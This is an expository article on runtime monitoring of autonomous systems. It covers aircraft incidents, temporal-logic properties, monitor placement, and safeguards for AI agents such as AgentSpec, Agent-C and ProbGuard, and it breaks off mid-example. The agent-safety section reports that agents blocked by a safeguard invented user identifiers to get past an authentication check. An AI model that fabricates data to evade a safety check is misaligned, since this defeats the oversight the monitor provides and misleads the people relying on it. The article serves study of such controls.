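# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems: central and distributed monitors

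## What a runtime monitor is and why autonomous systems need one

Runtime monitoring means checking a system's behaviour against stated requirements while the system operates. The component that does this is called a runtime monitor, and computer scientists usually call the field runtime verification. Aerospace engineers adopted it to protect against faults that remain after testing. Researchers have recently applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. In the broad sense, an agent is any system that acts on its own, including a spacecraft or a robot.

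When many agents work together, designers must decide where to monitor them. A central monitor receives observations from every agent, while distributed monitors are located at different agents and may exchange messages to reach a verdict. The same terms apply to both, and the example of a single drone is enough to introduce them.

### The parts of a monitor

A runtime monitor can check that a drone stays below its height limit of 120 metres. The drone is the system under observation, a term that *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Goodloe and Pike, 2010), a survey for NASA, also applies to programs, hardware and networks. In flight the drone sends out altitude readings, say 80, 97, 112 and 121 metres, and the ordered record of those readings is the trace. The height limit becomes a property once it is stated precisely enough to check against a trace, in this case as "every reading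 is below 120 metres". The monitor reads the trace and returns a verdict on whether the property holds.

After the first three readings, the monitor can establish only that no violation has happened yet. The drone may still climb, so "satisfied" would be premature, and many monitors have a third verdict, "inconclusive", for this situation. The reading of 121 changes the verdict to "violated", and no later reading can change it back, since descending to 100 metres does not undo the breach. A monitor misses a violation if it does not report the breach at 121, and raises a false alarm if it reports one at 112.

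Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, defines such a monitor for AI agents as a small abstract machine with a set of states Q, a starting state, an alphabet Σ of observations, and two functions. The function δ: Q × Σ → Q maps the current state and a new observation to the next state, and λ assigns each state a verdict or no verdict. The drone's monitor needs only the states "no breach so far" and "breached", and any reading of 120 or more moves it to "breached", so it never has to store the flight's past readings. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes the monitor's operation as a loop. The monitor observes an event, appends it to the trace and evaluates every safety property. If a property is violated, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back the agent's work or alerts someone. If the verdict is inconclusive, it advances a watchdog counter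 for that property and continues.

Much of the practical difficulty is in obtaining the trace. The drone rule may be about height above the ground, which a pressure sensor does not measure directly. In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Goodloe reports from NASA case studies that obtaining the data needed to check a specification was often a serious obstacle and sometimes stopped the work. Engineers could not read values inside closed hardware, or the sensor data was in the wrong coordinate system, and at times they had to rewrite the specification in terms of what they could observe.

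Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from a history τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer for that history. Ferrando states that an exact monitor exists only if obs(τ) = obs(τ′) always implies b(τ) = b(τ′). If the drone rounds its altitude to the nearest ten metres before sending it, 118 and 122 both arrive as 120, and the monitor cannot distinguish the legal flight from the illegal one.

### Testing, logging and steering

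Testing and proof both come before operation. A test runs the system on chosen inputs, and a proof covers every behaviour of a model, which may differ from the system that was built. A monitor examines only the execution in progress, in its actual environment.

Logging only collects a trace, and Goodloe and Pike note that "monitor" once usually meant just that. They describe a Boeing 777 incident that shows why logging alone can be insufficient. In June 2001 an accelerometer on the aircraft failed but kept putting out high values. The maintenance computer recorded the failure, but the crew could not read that record directly, and the unit that supplied flight data did not check it at start-up. On 1 August 2005, as the aircraft climbed out of Perth, another accelerometer failed, and a software bug brought the first one's false data back into use. The nose pitched up and the indicated speed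 fell from 270 to 158 knots. The log had contained evidence of the first failure for four years, but nothing had used it to produce a timely verdict. Offline monitoring, which evaluates a stored trace afterwards, does produce verdicts, but too late to prevent anything in the run it examines.

Steering is the action that follows a verdict. A drone above its altitude limit could descend, hover, land or cut its motors, and which of these is safe depends on what is below it. Goodloe counts this choice among the hardest problems in the field, and Goodloe and Pike treat it as a separate concern from monitoring. Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) describes an incident that supports this separation. In May 1997, the display system of an American Airlines Airbus A300 registered a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset itself. The roll was real, and the pilots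 lost their instruments while recovering from an upset. The automatic reset endangered the aircraft, whereas the false alarm alone would have been a nuisance.

Steering can prevent a violation if the monitor controls commands before they are carried out, but if the monitor only observes the results, steering can only respond. A monitor that reads an altitude of 121 metres detects the breach too late to prevent it, whereas one that holds back a command to climb to 130 metres until it reaches a verdict can stop the breach. Ferrando makes this distinction for AI agents, using the example of an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident and must have approval and a recent checkpoint before it changes anything. If the monitor holds the agent's request and rejects it, the change never happens, but the attempt should still be recorded.

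Monitors also differ in how they attach to the software. An in-line monitor is part of the monitored code, while an out-line monitor runs as a separate process. In the early Anna Consistency Checking System, which used in-line monitors, programmers annotated Ada programs with properties, and the system generated functions that ran at the annotated places. In-line checks can catch an internal value at the moment it changes, but they take processor time from the program, which can disrupt its schedule, and regulators may want the altered system certified again. Goodloe and Pike therefore prefer out-line monitors wherever a missed deadline counts as a failure.

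Copilot, the monitoring framework that Goodloe's group built, similarly keeps its monitors separate from the program they observe. The monitors run as dedicated threads and sample the program's variables through shared memory, so they can miss a value that changes and changes back between samples. For example, if a drone reaches 121 metres for half a second, a trace sampled once a second may not show it.

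### Why autonomy moves assurance to run time

"Increasingly autonomous" is a term from American aviation. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a spectrum from today's autopilots to systems that could take over nearly everything a pilot does. Its main case is in between, an airliner where software replaces one of the two pilots.

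Certification of aircraft software has relied on predictability. Engineers write requirements, build to them, and test until they have exercised the code thoroughly. Goodloe points out that DO-178C, the standard guidance for airborne software, has no provisions for a system whose behaviour is unpredictable at the time of certification. A system that learns is unpredictable in this way because its behaviour depends on what it has learned. Alves and colleagues add that a neural network typically has no conventional requirement to test against, only a set of training examples, and that exercising every part of its structure may reveal little about what it has learned. Similarly, nobody can list the cases beforehand if software plans its actions during operation in response to circumstances, or if a language model picks both the action and its arguments.

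More testing is unlikely to make up for this. Goodloe and Pike put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure in flight-critical electronics at one in a billion per hour. In later slides, *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby compares about 10⁹ hours of operational life for all aircraft of one type with roughly 10⁵ hours of feasible testing. After 10⁵ hours without failure, the chance of another 10⁵ failure-free hours is about even, and the chance of 10⁹ is negligible. Confidence in such a low failure rate has to come from knowledge of the design, which is limited for a learned system.

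Monitoring avoids part of the problem because checking an action is often far easier than choosing it. Software that decides when to retract the landing gear may need complicated logic. In an example from Alves and colleagues, a monitor for safe flight might only check that the gear is retracted whenever the aircraft is above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in emergencies. Goodloe describes a more demanding case, in which algorithms replan an aircraft's path in flight. Nobody could give the required assurance that each new path would keep aircraft apart, typically by five nautical miles. However, NASA researchers had a formula, validated by simulation and mathematical proof, that uses relative position and velocity to determine whether a planned manoeuvre preserves the separation. A monitor can apply this formula to any manoeuvre the planner proposes, even if nobody predicted it.

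A runtime monitor can check only the requirements that people can state precisely. Goodloe concedes that "Do not behave erratically", though a sensible instruction to an adult, is very hard to turn into a property. The monitor must also determine the system's current situation, such as whether an aircraft is on the ground, and that can be difficult too.

### Runtime certification

Rushby's 2008 paper turned these considerations into a proposal about certification itself. To certify a system is to judge that deploying it will not pose unacceptable risks, and Rushby wanted that judgement to rest on an explicit argument from evidence to claims. In its formal version, parts of the argument are theorems of the form

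A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that the design S meets the requirement R provided that the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true. Engineers can establish the theorem before the system enters service. Whether the assumptions are true on a particular day is a question about the world, and for some of them a monitor can answer it. Part of the evidence for certification then arrives during operation, and this is what Rushby, calling the phrase provocative, named runtime certification.

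The emphasis on assumptions comes from Rushby's argument that critical software usually does what its requirements demand, so the most likely source of trouble is a situation its designers assumed would not occur. The Perth incident fits this argument, because the restart procedure in the flight-data unit assumed at most one faulty accelerometer and there were two. Rushby doubted that anyone could have monitored that assumption directly, since faulty components are not always detectable. The maintenance record that Goodloe and Pike describe makes monitoring it seem somewhat more feasible, because the aircraft already carried evidence about one of the two faulty accelerometers.

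Rushby did not propose this as a replacement for assurance before deployment. A broken assumption may be harmless in the circumstances, and recording it may be enough. Work on AI agents has reached a similar position. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a necessary layer of validation, but not a substitute for other evidence. It finds that most monitoring papers specify local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulation and audit.

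Goodloe writes that runtime verification (RV) can protect a system that engineers cannot otherwise assure, "but only if the RV itself can be trusted". A monitor may have the wrong specification or a faulty translation of the right one, or it may fail from the same fault that disables the system. An attacker who manages to provoke a violation could also use the monitor's steering response to shut the system down. An untrustworthy monitor also weakens the case for monitoring, because it encourages people to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

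### What "pervasive" adds

A conventional monitor checks a single function. In a fuel management system, for example, it checks the inputs and outputs against that system's requirements. Alves and colleagues propose "pervasive monitoring", which constantly checks the entire aircraft and its surroundings, including what the human pilot does, against models of safe flight drawn from aviation rules and handbooks. They propose this because a learned function may have no requirements of its own to check, and because the ultimate goal is the safety of the aircraft.

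An incident in Rushby's 2008 paper shows that a system can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks held plenty. The computer in charge was issuing correct pumping commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the data bus, and the backup systems did not start. The requirements themselves were at fault, so checking the computers against them would have found nothing wrong, but checking how the fuel was distributed among the tanks might well have revealed the problem.

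Pervasive monitoring can also work at several levels. In *Monitoring Hierarchical Systems for Safety Assurance*, Wotawa and Lewitschnig propose passing results from lower monitors to higher ones, which can then reach verdicts that the lower monitors could not. The term "pervasive monitoring" does not specify where the monitors sit. Alves and colleagues assume that all the data is available at one site, which they find reasonable for a large airliner but less so for smaller aircraft. Rushby suggests several small independent monitors in his slides and labels the idea speculation.

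How good would such a monitor have to be? Alves and colleagues bound the risk per unit of time by

c₁ × (F_A × P_M1) + c₂ × P_M2

Here F_A is the probability that the aircraft, with its pilot and automation, gets into a potentially unsafe condition. P_M1 is the probability that the monitor misses that condition, P_M2 is the probability of a false alarm, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm. The product F_A × P_M1 must be around 10⁻⁹ per hour. They suggest 0.1 for P_M1, which they admit is arbitrary, and about 10⁻⁴ for P_M2, or one false alarm per aircraft per year. Achieving both is hard because a monitor that misses little tends to raise more false alarms. Multiplying F_A by P_M1 is valid only if the monitor does not fail for the same reasons as the aircraft.

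These concerns suggest comparing central and distributed arrangements on coverage, detection latency and independence. Coverage is the share of relevant behaviour, and of possible violations, that an arrangement can detect. Detection latency is the time from a violation to the monitor's verdict on it. Independence is the degree to which a monitor keeps working despite faults in the system it watches.

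## What monitors check

The drone's height limit is about the simplest property a monitor can check, because a single reading can show a breach. Many requirements involve order or time, such as an approval that must come before an action or a reply that must follow a request. Monitors apply rules to single actions, temporal rules to sequences, and statistically derived limits to learned components. Most recently, they have used language models to assess whether behaviour complies with a written policy. The type of property determines how much of the trace a monitor must store and which verdicts it can reach while the system is running.

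### Safety and liveness

A safety property, such as the drone's height limit, requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, and the trace up to that moment is a bad prefix, meaning a finite trace that violates the property however it continues.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drone landing. Every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the property, so no finite trace can refute it. After ten hours in the air, the drone could still land in the eleventh. A monitor can confirm this property when the drone lands, but until then its verdict is undecided, and it can never report a violation.

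By contrast, a monitor for a safety property, such as the height limit, can refute the property but usually cannot confirm it during operation.

Adding a deadline turns the landing requirement into a safety property. "The drone lands within 30 minutes of take-off" has bad prefixes, namely all traces with 30 minutes of flight and no landing. The new requirement is stricter, because a drone that lands after 31 minutes violates it but satisfies the original. A poorly chosen deadline causes either false alarms or late verdicts.

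### One requirement in three forms

Suppose a ground station regularly asks a drone for its position. In plain words, the requirement is that whenever the station sends a request, the drone replies within two steps. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. With a bound on F, the requirement becomes

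G (request → F≤2 reply)

where F≤2 means "now or in one of the next two steps".

This formula refers to future steps, which the monitor has not yet received. A stream equation avoids the problem by looking back. It treats each input as a stream with one value per step and computes an output stream from present and past values. Copilot, the NASA framework, takes its specifications in this form. Here the output late[t] is true if a request from two steps ago still has no reply:

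late[t] = request[t−2] ∧ ¬reply[t−2] ∧ ¬reply[t−1] ∧ ¬reply[t]

Values before step 1 count as false, and the monitor needs to store only the previous two steps. Its verdicts on a five-step trace are as follows.

| Step | Event | Request from step 1 | Request from step 3 | Request from step 5 | Whole requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | undecided | | | undecided |
| 2 | reply | true | | | undecided |
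| 3 | request | true | undecided | | undecided |
| 4 | none | true | undecided | | undecided |
| 5 | request | true | false | undecided | false |

The drone answers the first request in time. The deadline for the second passes at step 5 without a reply, so late[5] is true and the whole requirement is false from then on. The drone has until step 7 to answer the last request. Even if the drone had answered every request, the whole requirement would never have become true during operation, because the station could always send another.

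Ferrando points out that a bound counted in observations also depends on which observations reach the monitor. Suppose a filter drops step 4 because nothing happened in it. The unanswered request then appears only one step old at step 5, and the verdict changes from false to undecided. A bound in seconds avoids this error but requires reliable timestamps.

The example also assumes that one trace contains both the requests and the replies. Checking a global property, such as the agreement between flight computers that Goodloe and Pike discuss, requires traces from several agents.

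### Rules on a single action

For AI agents, the simplest check is a rule about an action the agent is about to take. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a list of conditions and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is the transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule counts as violated when all its conditions are true, so the conditions describe unsafe behaviour. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the language model reconsider its step.

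AgentSpec attaches to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, when AgentSpec can still prevent it; after the agent observes the result; and when the agent finishes its task.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of agent. They gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with 25 handwritten rules, and report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions. However, their results by category add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which inspection showed that the code lacked the requested flaw. Reviewers also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

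For an agent controlling a robotic arm, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. A driving agent obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. These are good results, but the rule writers worked from descriptions of the risks that the tests contained.

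The checks are fast. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robotic arm, whose runs averaged 9.82 seconds. The check times do not include the response. Stopping the agent takes almost no time, but asking a user or a language model means waiting for the answer.

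Writing the rules takes expert effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robotic arm, the abstract reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that nearly all flagged actions were hazardous but that the rules missed 29% of hazards. Elsewhere, the paper gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is hard to reconcile with that recall. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant. Another rule missed the hazard of heating a kettle filled with wine.

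### Temporal rules on a sequence

AgentSpec's conditions can refer to an agent's history, but its language has no operators for expressing order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, a system that has them. Its operators apply to tool calls, which are an agent's requests to run particular functions, such as looking up a customer's order. "Before" requires an earlier tool call, "After" requires a later one, and "Seq" requires one call followed by another.

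In one test case, a customer-service agent must identify a user before it shows any order details. The corresponding "Before" rule requires an earlier call that successfully looked up a user by email address. The order must also exist and belong to that user. Because the call history alone may not reveal who owns an order, Agent-C checks ownership by reading the current state of the order system through functions that the tool developers supply.

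Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas. When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, to check whether the extended trace still complies. If it does not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can restart generation from an earlier point in the text. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C must resubmit the whole prompt, which uses more tokens. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it adds an error message to the model's input.

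An "After" rule, such as the requirement that an agent close any file it opens, resembles a liveness property. The rule sets no deadline, so the agent could still comply later in the session, and a monitor can confirm a violation only when the session ends. Agent-C therefore runs another check when the model tries to finish. If a required call is missing, the published algorithm ends the session with an error status and does not force the agent to make the call. The system can thus prevent violations of "Before" rules but may only detect violations of "After" rules.

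Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service. Compliance with the tool-use policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed in compliance with policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. For open-weight models, average compliance was 37.79% without safeguards, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. AgentSpec achieved full compliance in its own driving tests, so such figures depend heavily on the setting. Agent-C should produce full compliance by design, provided that the formal rules express the policy correctly.

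A temporal rule must also specify whether it applies to attempts or completed actions. Ferrando considers the rule that an agent must never request an unapproved change. If the agent requests one and the monitor blocks it, the request has still happened, so the rule stays violated for the rest of the trace. A monitor that blocks whenever its rule is violated would then reject all later requests, including approved ones. If the rule applies to completed changes instead, the monitor can reject the first request and allow another once the change is approved. The record of approval must come from a trusted source, because language model output reporting an approval is not evidence that anyone gave it.

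### Statistical checks on learned components

Engineers can measure the conditions under which a neural network performs well, and a monitor can then check whether those conditions hold. This avoids having to write down the correct output for every camera image, which nobody can do. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies this approach to an uncrewed aircraft that follows a runway centreline. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. All the tests took place in a flight simulator.

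A NASA framework named SYSAI does the statistical work before operation. It runs the simulated aircraft under chosen conditions, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to select the next runs. Because each run takes about three minutes, SYSAI concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where another run is most informative. The analysis identifies a region of starting positions and headings outside which the aircraft may stray more than 40 feet from the centreline. It also showed that performance dropped after 2 p.m. The network's training images were all from 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway.

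A monitor named R2U2 then checks these limits on board, using signals sampled once a second. It checks, for example, that the starting point lies in the safe region and that the local time is between 9:00 and 14:30. Other rules are temporal. If cte is the estimated distance to the right of the centreline, he the estimated heading error to the right and θ a threshold, one rule is

¬G₁₀ₛ (cte > θ ∧ he > 0)

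where G₁₀ₛ means "throughout a period of ten seconds". The aircraft may not stay near the right edge, pointing further right, for longer than that. Tolerating shorter episodes reduces false alarms. There is also a deadline for reaching the end of the runway, which replaces an unbounded "eventually". When a rule fails, control can pass to a second network that performs better in the current conditions, or to a trusted fallback if neither network is suitable.

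The ten-second rule is weak because it relies on cte and he, which are outputs of the network it monitors. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the rule is satisfied even as the aircraft leaves the runway. He and Schumann partly compensate for this by requiring that the outputs neither freeze nor jump, and by checking camera image quality. They also include a navigation signal such as GPS, although they do not treat its measurements as verified. They do not report how often the complete monitor misses violations or raises false alarms.

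Statistics can also describe the behaviour of an entire agent. *ProbGuard* (2025) groups an agent's situations into symbolic states and learns a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If p(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, the probability r(s) of eventually reaching an unsafe state satisfies

r(s) = Σ p(s, s′) r(s′)

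with r = 1 for unsafe states and r = 0 for states that cannot lead to one. Suppose an agent moves directly to an unsafe state with probability 0.1 and to a risky state with probability 0.3, and half of all runs from the risky state end badly. If its other moves are safe, its current risk is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor can intervene once this number exceeds a threshold, before any violation occurs.

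*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, summarises ProbGuard's results. In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, with 80.4% of tasks still completed. The method needs records of earlier runs in the same domain, and its forecasts are limited by how its symbolic states are defined. If a safe history and a dangerous one lead to the same state, the model assigns both the same risk.

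### Language models as judges

Some policies, such as an instruction to be considerate towards a distressed customer, are difficult to express formally. A language model can assess whether the agent's behaviour complies with such a policy as written. This makes monitoring more flexible but loses soundness, the guarantee that any behaviour a monitor approves complies with the policy.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with a judge of this type, DynaGuard. In one test, a user asked to return a camera, and the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the user. DynaGuard did not prevent this, although the policy required identification. On average, open-weight agents with DynaGuard complied in 73.8% of cases, about twice the rate without safeguards. In the retail tests with Qwen3-32B, however, the agent completed only 9.57% of tasks in compliance with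 policy, compared with 25.52% without a safeguard. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, and other judges may perform better. Dantas and colleagues cite another study in which language models checking task plans achieved up to 90% recall and 100% precision. They also caution that a model that can produce an unsafe plan may be able to justify it, and judges built on similar models can make the same errors.

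Language models can also play a more limited role by helping to write formal rules. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that constructing and enforcing monitors should remain formal, while language models translate requirements and suggest how a trace may continue. If a suggestion proves unreliable, the monitor discards it and returns to ordinary checking.

Translating safety rules into formulas can introduce errors. On a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues discuss, GPT-4o produced formal planning problems with valid syntax in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These results may not apply to safety rules or to models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Kamath and colleagues report that newer models can translate policies into Agent-C's language. A person still needs to review the translation, because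 a monitor with the wrong formula can report compliance during unsafe behaviour.

### What remains unmeasured for AI agents

The reported results omit much of what someone would need to know before deploying these systems. Dantas and colleagues compared overhead figures for six enforcement systems and found one in milliseconds only for AgentSpec. None of the studies in their review measures how much monitoring lengthens a complete task. No study compares ProbGuard's warnings with blocking on the same tasks, and no benchmark measures together which properties a system can express, how much delay it adds and how many tasks end safely. They also compared the safety domains of seven verification and enforcement systems, none of which has been fully evaluated for safety among several agents.

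Blocking unsafe actions may also do little to help agents complete tasks safely. In one study in the review, again on τ-bench, a safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguard blocked one route, the agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check, and they often got stuck in repeated failures. The review calls this the verifier tax. Agent-C's higher completion rates on the same benchmark suggest that systems can avoid this problem by helping the agent find a permitted alternative. But the two studies used different models and different safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

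Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims they assess, which means further studies are likely to find substantially different figures. The seven include full compliance through temporal rules, ProbGuard's warning times and the verifier tax.

### When a property does not match the event

A monitor that evaluates its property correctly can still do harm if the property is a poor indicator of the event it is meant to detect. On American Airlines Flight 903, an A300, in 1997, the system needed to detect corrupt sensor data and treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of it. The monitor met its specification, but the roll was real, and the resulting reset blanked the pilots' displays.

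The rule is reasonable in ordinary flight, and a short calculation shows why it fails in an upset. After a reading above 40, the odds that the data is corrupt are

prior odds × P(reading > 40 | corrupt data) / P(reading > 40 | genuine data)

An airliner in normal flight almost never rolls fast enough to exceed the 40-degree limit, so a reading above it is strong evidence of corrupted data. In a violent roll, genuine readings also exceed the limit, so a high reading is hardly evidence of corruption at all. The check was therefore least reliable during violent rolls, when the pilots most needed their displays. Testing the software against the 40-degree rule would not have exposed the problem, because the software followed the rule. Comparing independent roll sensors might have worked better, since agreement would have suggested a real roll.

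Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use "correctness" for agreement with requirements, which are often quite detailed, and "perfection" for the complete absence of critical failures. In these terms, the monitor on Flight 903 was correct but not perfect. They recommend deriving critical properties from the safety case for the whole system, since the detailed requirements of a subsystem are often wrong, as they were in the A340 fuel emergency. Even then, the documented properties may be mistaken, and an event that everyone later recognises as a failure may not violate any of them, even if the software has been proven to meet its specification.

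Plausibility checks can also fail by accepting false data. Littlewood and Rushby attribute an October 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

Properties for AI agents use substitutes too. In the runway example, the rule uses the time of day as a substitute for good lighting, which also depends on the season and the weather. Agent-C's authentication rule is meant to ensure that the person asking about an order is the customer who placed it, but it checks only that the agent looked up an email address and that the account found owns the order. An impostor who knows the customer's email address could satisfy every condition, and the monitor would correctly report that the agent had complied.

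## Where monitors can be placed

A monitor can check a property that involves several agents only if it receives the relevant traces. Goodloe and Pike argue that the monitors of a distributed system are simply additional processes in that system. A monitor may have a better clock than the other processes, or a channel from each of them, but it cannot observe the whole system from outside. It relies on messages, which can be late, corrupted or lost. Its placement determines which messages it receives and which parts of the system it can disrupt if it fails.

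Goodloe and Pike describe three architectures for monitoring a group of computers that exchange data over a bus, a shared communication line. The simplest adds a monitor that listens on that bus. Another gives a single monitor a dedicated bus, and the most elaborate puts a monitor at every process and links the monitors through their own network. All three are conceptual designs meant as a starting point for research.

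### Four requirements

Goodloe and Pike judge a monitoring architecture by four requirements. Functionality means that the monitor does not change the system's behaviour unless the system violates its specification. Schedulability means that monitoring does not make a system that meets its specification miss its deadlines, for example by taking processor time or bandwidth. Reliability means that the system is at least as reliable with the monitor as without it. Certifiability means that adding the monitor does not require significant changes to the system's code, although most monitoring frameworks of the time did change the code.

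Slides from Pike's company, Galois (2011), also list functionality, certifiability and timing, but their fourth item is size, weight and power. Limits on these can rule out a second network on a small vehicle.

A monitored system can meet the reliability requirement even if the monitor sometimes causes failures. Suppose a system fails with probability 10⁻ˣ per hour. If engineers connect a monitor that takes no corrective action but whose faults can spread to the system, the probability rises to 10⁻ʸ, with y smaller than x. If the monitor also corrects faults in the system, the probability may fall to 10⁻ᶻ, with z larger than x, and the monitored system then meets the requirement.

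A simple calculation shows when this happens. Let p be the system's failure rate without a monitor, c the share of those failures that the monitor prevents, and m the rate of new failures that it causes. For small rates, the combined failure rate is about

(1 − c)p + m

and this is below p whenever m < cp. Take an invented system that fails once in a million hours, with a monitor that prevents 90% of those failures and causes one failure in a hundred million hours. The combined rate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about a ninth of the original. If the system had failed only once in a billion hours, the same monitor would have made it about ten times worse.

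Whether a monitor helps depends on how unreliable the system really is. Goodloe and Pike distinguish nominal reliability, which allows only for random hardware failures, from actual reliability, which also allows for design errors. A monitor that seems harmful when judged against nominal reliability may be well worth having if design errors make actual reliability much lower. All three of the spacecraft and aircraft incidents they examine involved design errors. But engineers rarely know a system's actual reliability beforehand.

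### A monitor on the system's own bus

The bus monitor needs the least hardware, just the monitor and its connection to the existing bus. It receives messages like any other process, checks them, and sends nothing unless it detects a catastrophic fault. In BusMoP, the monitor runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for a particular task, and reads the traffic between a computer's peripheral devices and its bus. One property it checks is that a certain control register changes only when it is not in use.

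This architecture does well on functionality and certifiability because the existing processes need no changes. The monitor uses no bandwidth while it is silent, but a faulty one might transmit constantly, a failure called babbling, and crowd out the system's own messages. Engineers could prevent this by making the monitor unable to transmit, but it would then need another way to raise an alarm.

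The main weakness is that the monitor can check a process only through the messages it sends, so a process with corrupted internal data looks healthy while its messages remain plausible. Goodloe and Pike add that the system's own processes could detect everything the monitor can if they ran the same checks. The monitor's trace can also differ from what happened at the communicating computers. Researchers who checked TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, against rules such as "acknowledgement numbers never decrease" found that messages could sit in buffers or disappear before reaching the monitor.

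### One monitor with a dedicated bus

The second architecture adds a separate monitoring bus connected to every process. Each process sends the monitor copies of selected messages it sent or received, along with any internal state the monitor needs. The monitor can then compare the processes with each other. For example, to check that every computer received the same sensor value, it first confirms that the copies belong to the same communication round and then compares them.

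The separate bus keeps monitoring traffic away from the system's messages, which helps with schedulability, but the processes still spend time sending the copies. Reliability depends on the implementation. A monitor much simpler than the system is less likely to contain design errors. If a monitor can fail only by stopping its output, its failure does no harm, but the system loses its protection.

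Certifiability is harder to achieve because each process needs extra code to send its copies. Goodloe and Pike call these changes "ostensibly minor", but their own certifiability requirement says that code changes are likely to require a full re-evaluation. Copilot samples variables through shared memory, which may reduce the problem if the monitor can access that memory.

All verdicts depend on one monitor and one bus. If the copy of a message changes on its way to the monitor, the monitor may report a disagreement that never occurred. Processes can send short checksums instead of whole messages, which saves bandwidth and leaves less data to corrupt. But two different messages can have the same checksum, and the monitor would then miss a real disagreement. A babbling process, which sends messages constantly, could also block the monitoring bus and prevent the monitor and the other processes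 from communicating.

Monitoring data does not always need a second cable. TTEthernet, a network for safety-critical systems, guarantees that ordinary traffic does not delay critical messages, so monitoring data could share a network with ordinary traffic.

### One monitor at each process

The distributed architecture has one monitor for each process and a network connecting the monitors. A monitor can run on the same computer as its process, which is cheaper, or on separate hardware, which makes it less likely that one fault disables both.

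Each distributed monitor can directly read the values its own process received, and the monitors exchange these values to check global properties. If the monitors may have Byzantine faults, in which one component appears differently to different observers, they need an exchange algorithm that tolerates such faults. A monitor can also act as a guardian that stops its own process from babbling. If one monitor fails, the others can keep working.

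Giving the monitors their own network makes it possible to add fault tolerance to an old system, since the monitors' network can tolerate faults even if the system's network cannot. But the monitors and their network may cost nearly as much as the system, and their complexity may make them less reliable than a single simple monitor. Functionality and reliability therefore depend on the monitors reaching correct verdicts together. The separate network protects schedulability by keeping monitoring messages off the system's own bus, where they could delay messages with hard deadlines. Goodloe and Pike warn of this problem in two earlier distributed designs that used the system's bus. Certifiability again depends on how each monitor obtains its process's data.

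### The steam boiler

Goodloe and Pike compare the architectures using a standard example from research on control software. A boiler turns water into steam, which drives a generator, and a controller switches four pumps on and off to replace the water. One sensor measures the water level q, another measures the steam rate v, and either may fail. The safety property is

v ≤ W and M₁ ≤ q ≤ M₂

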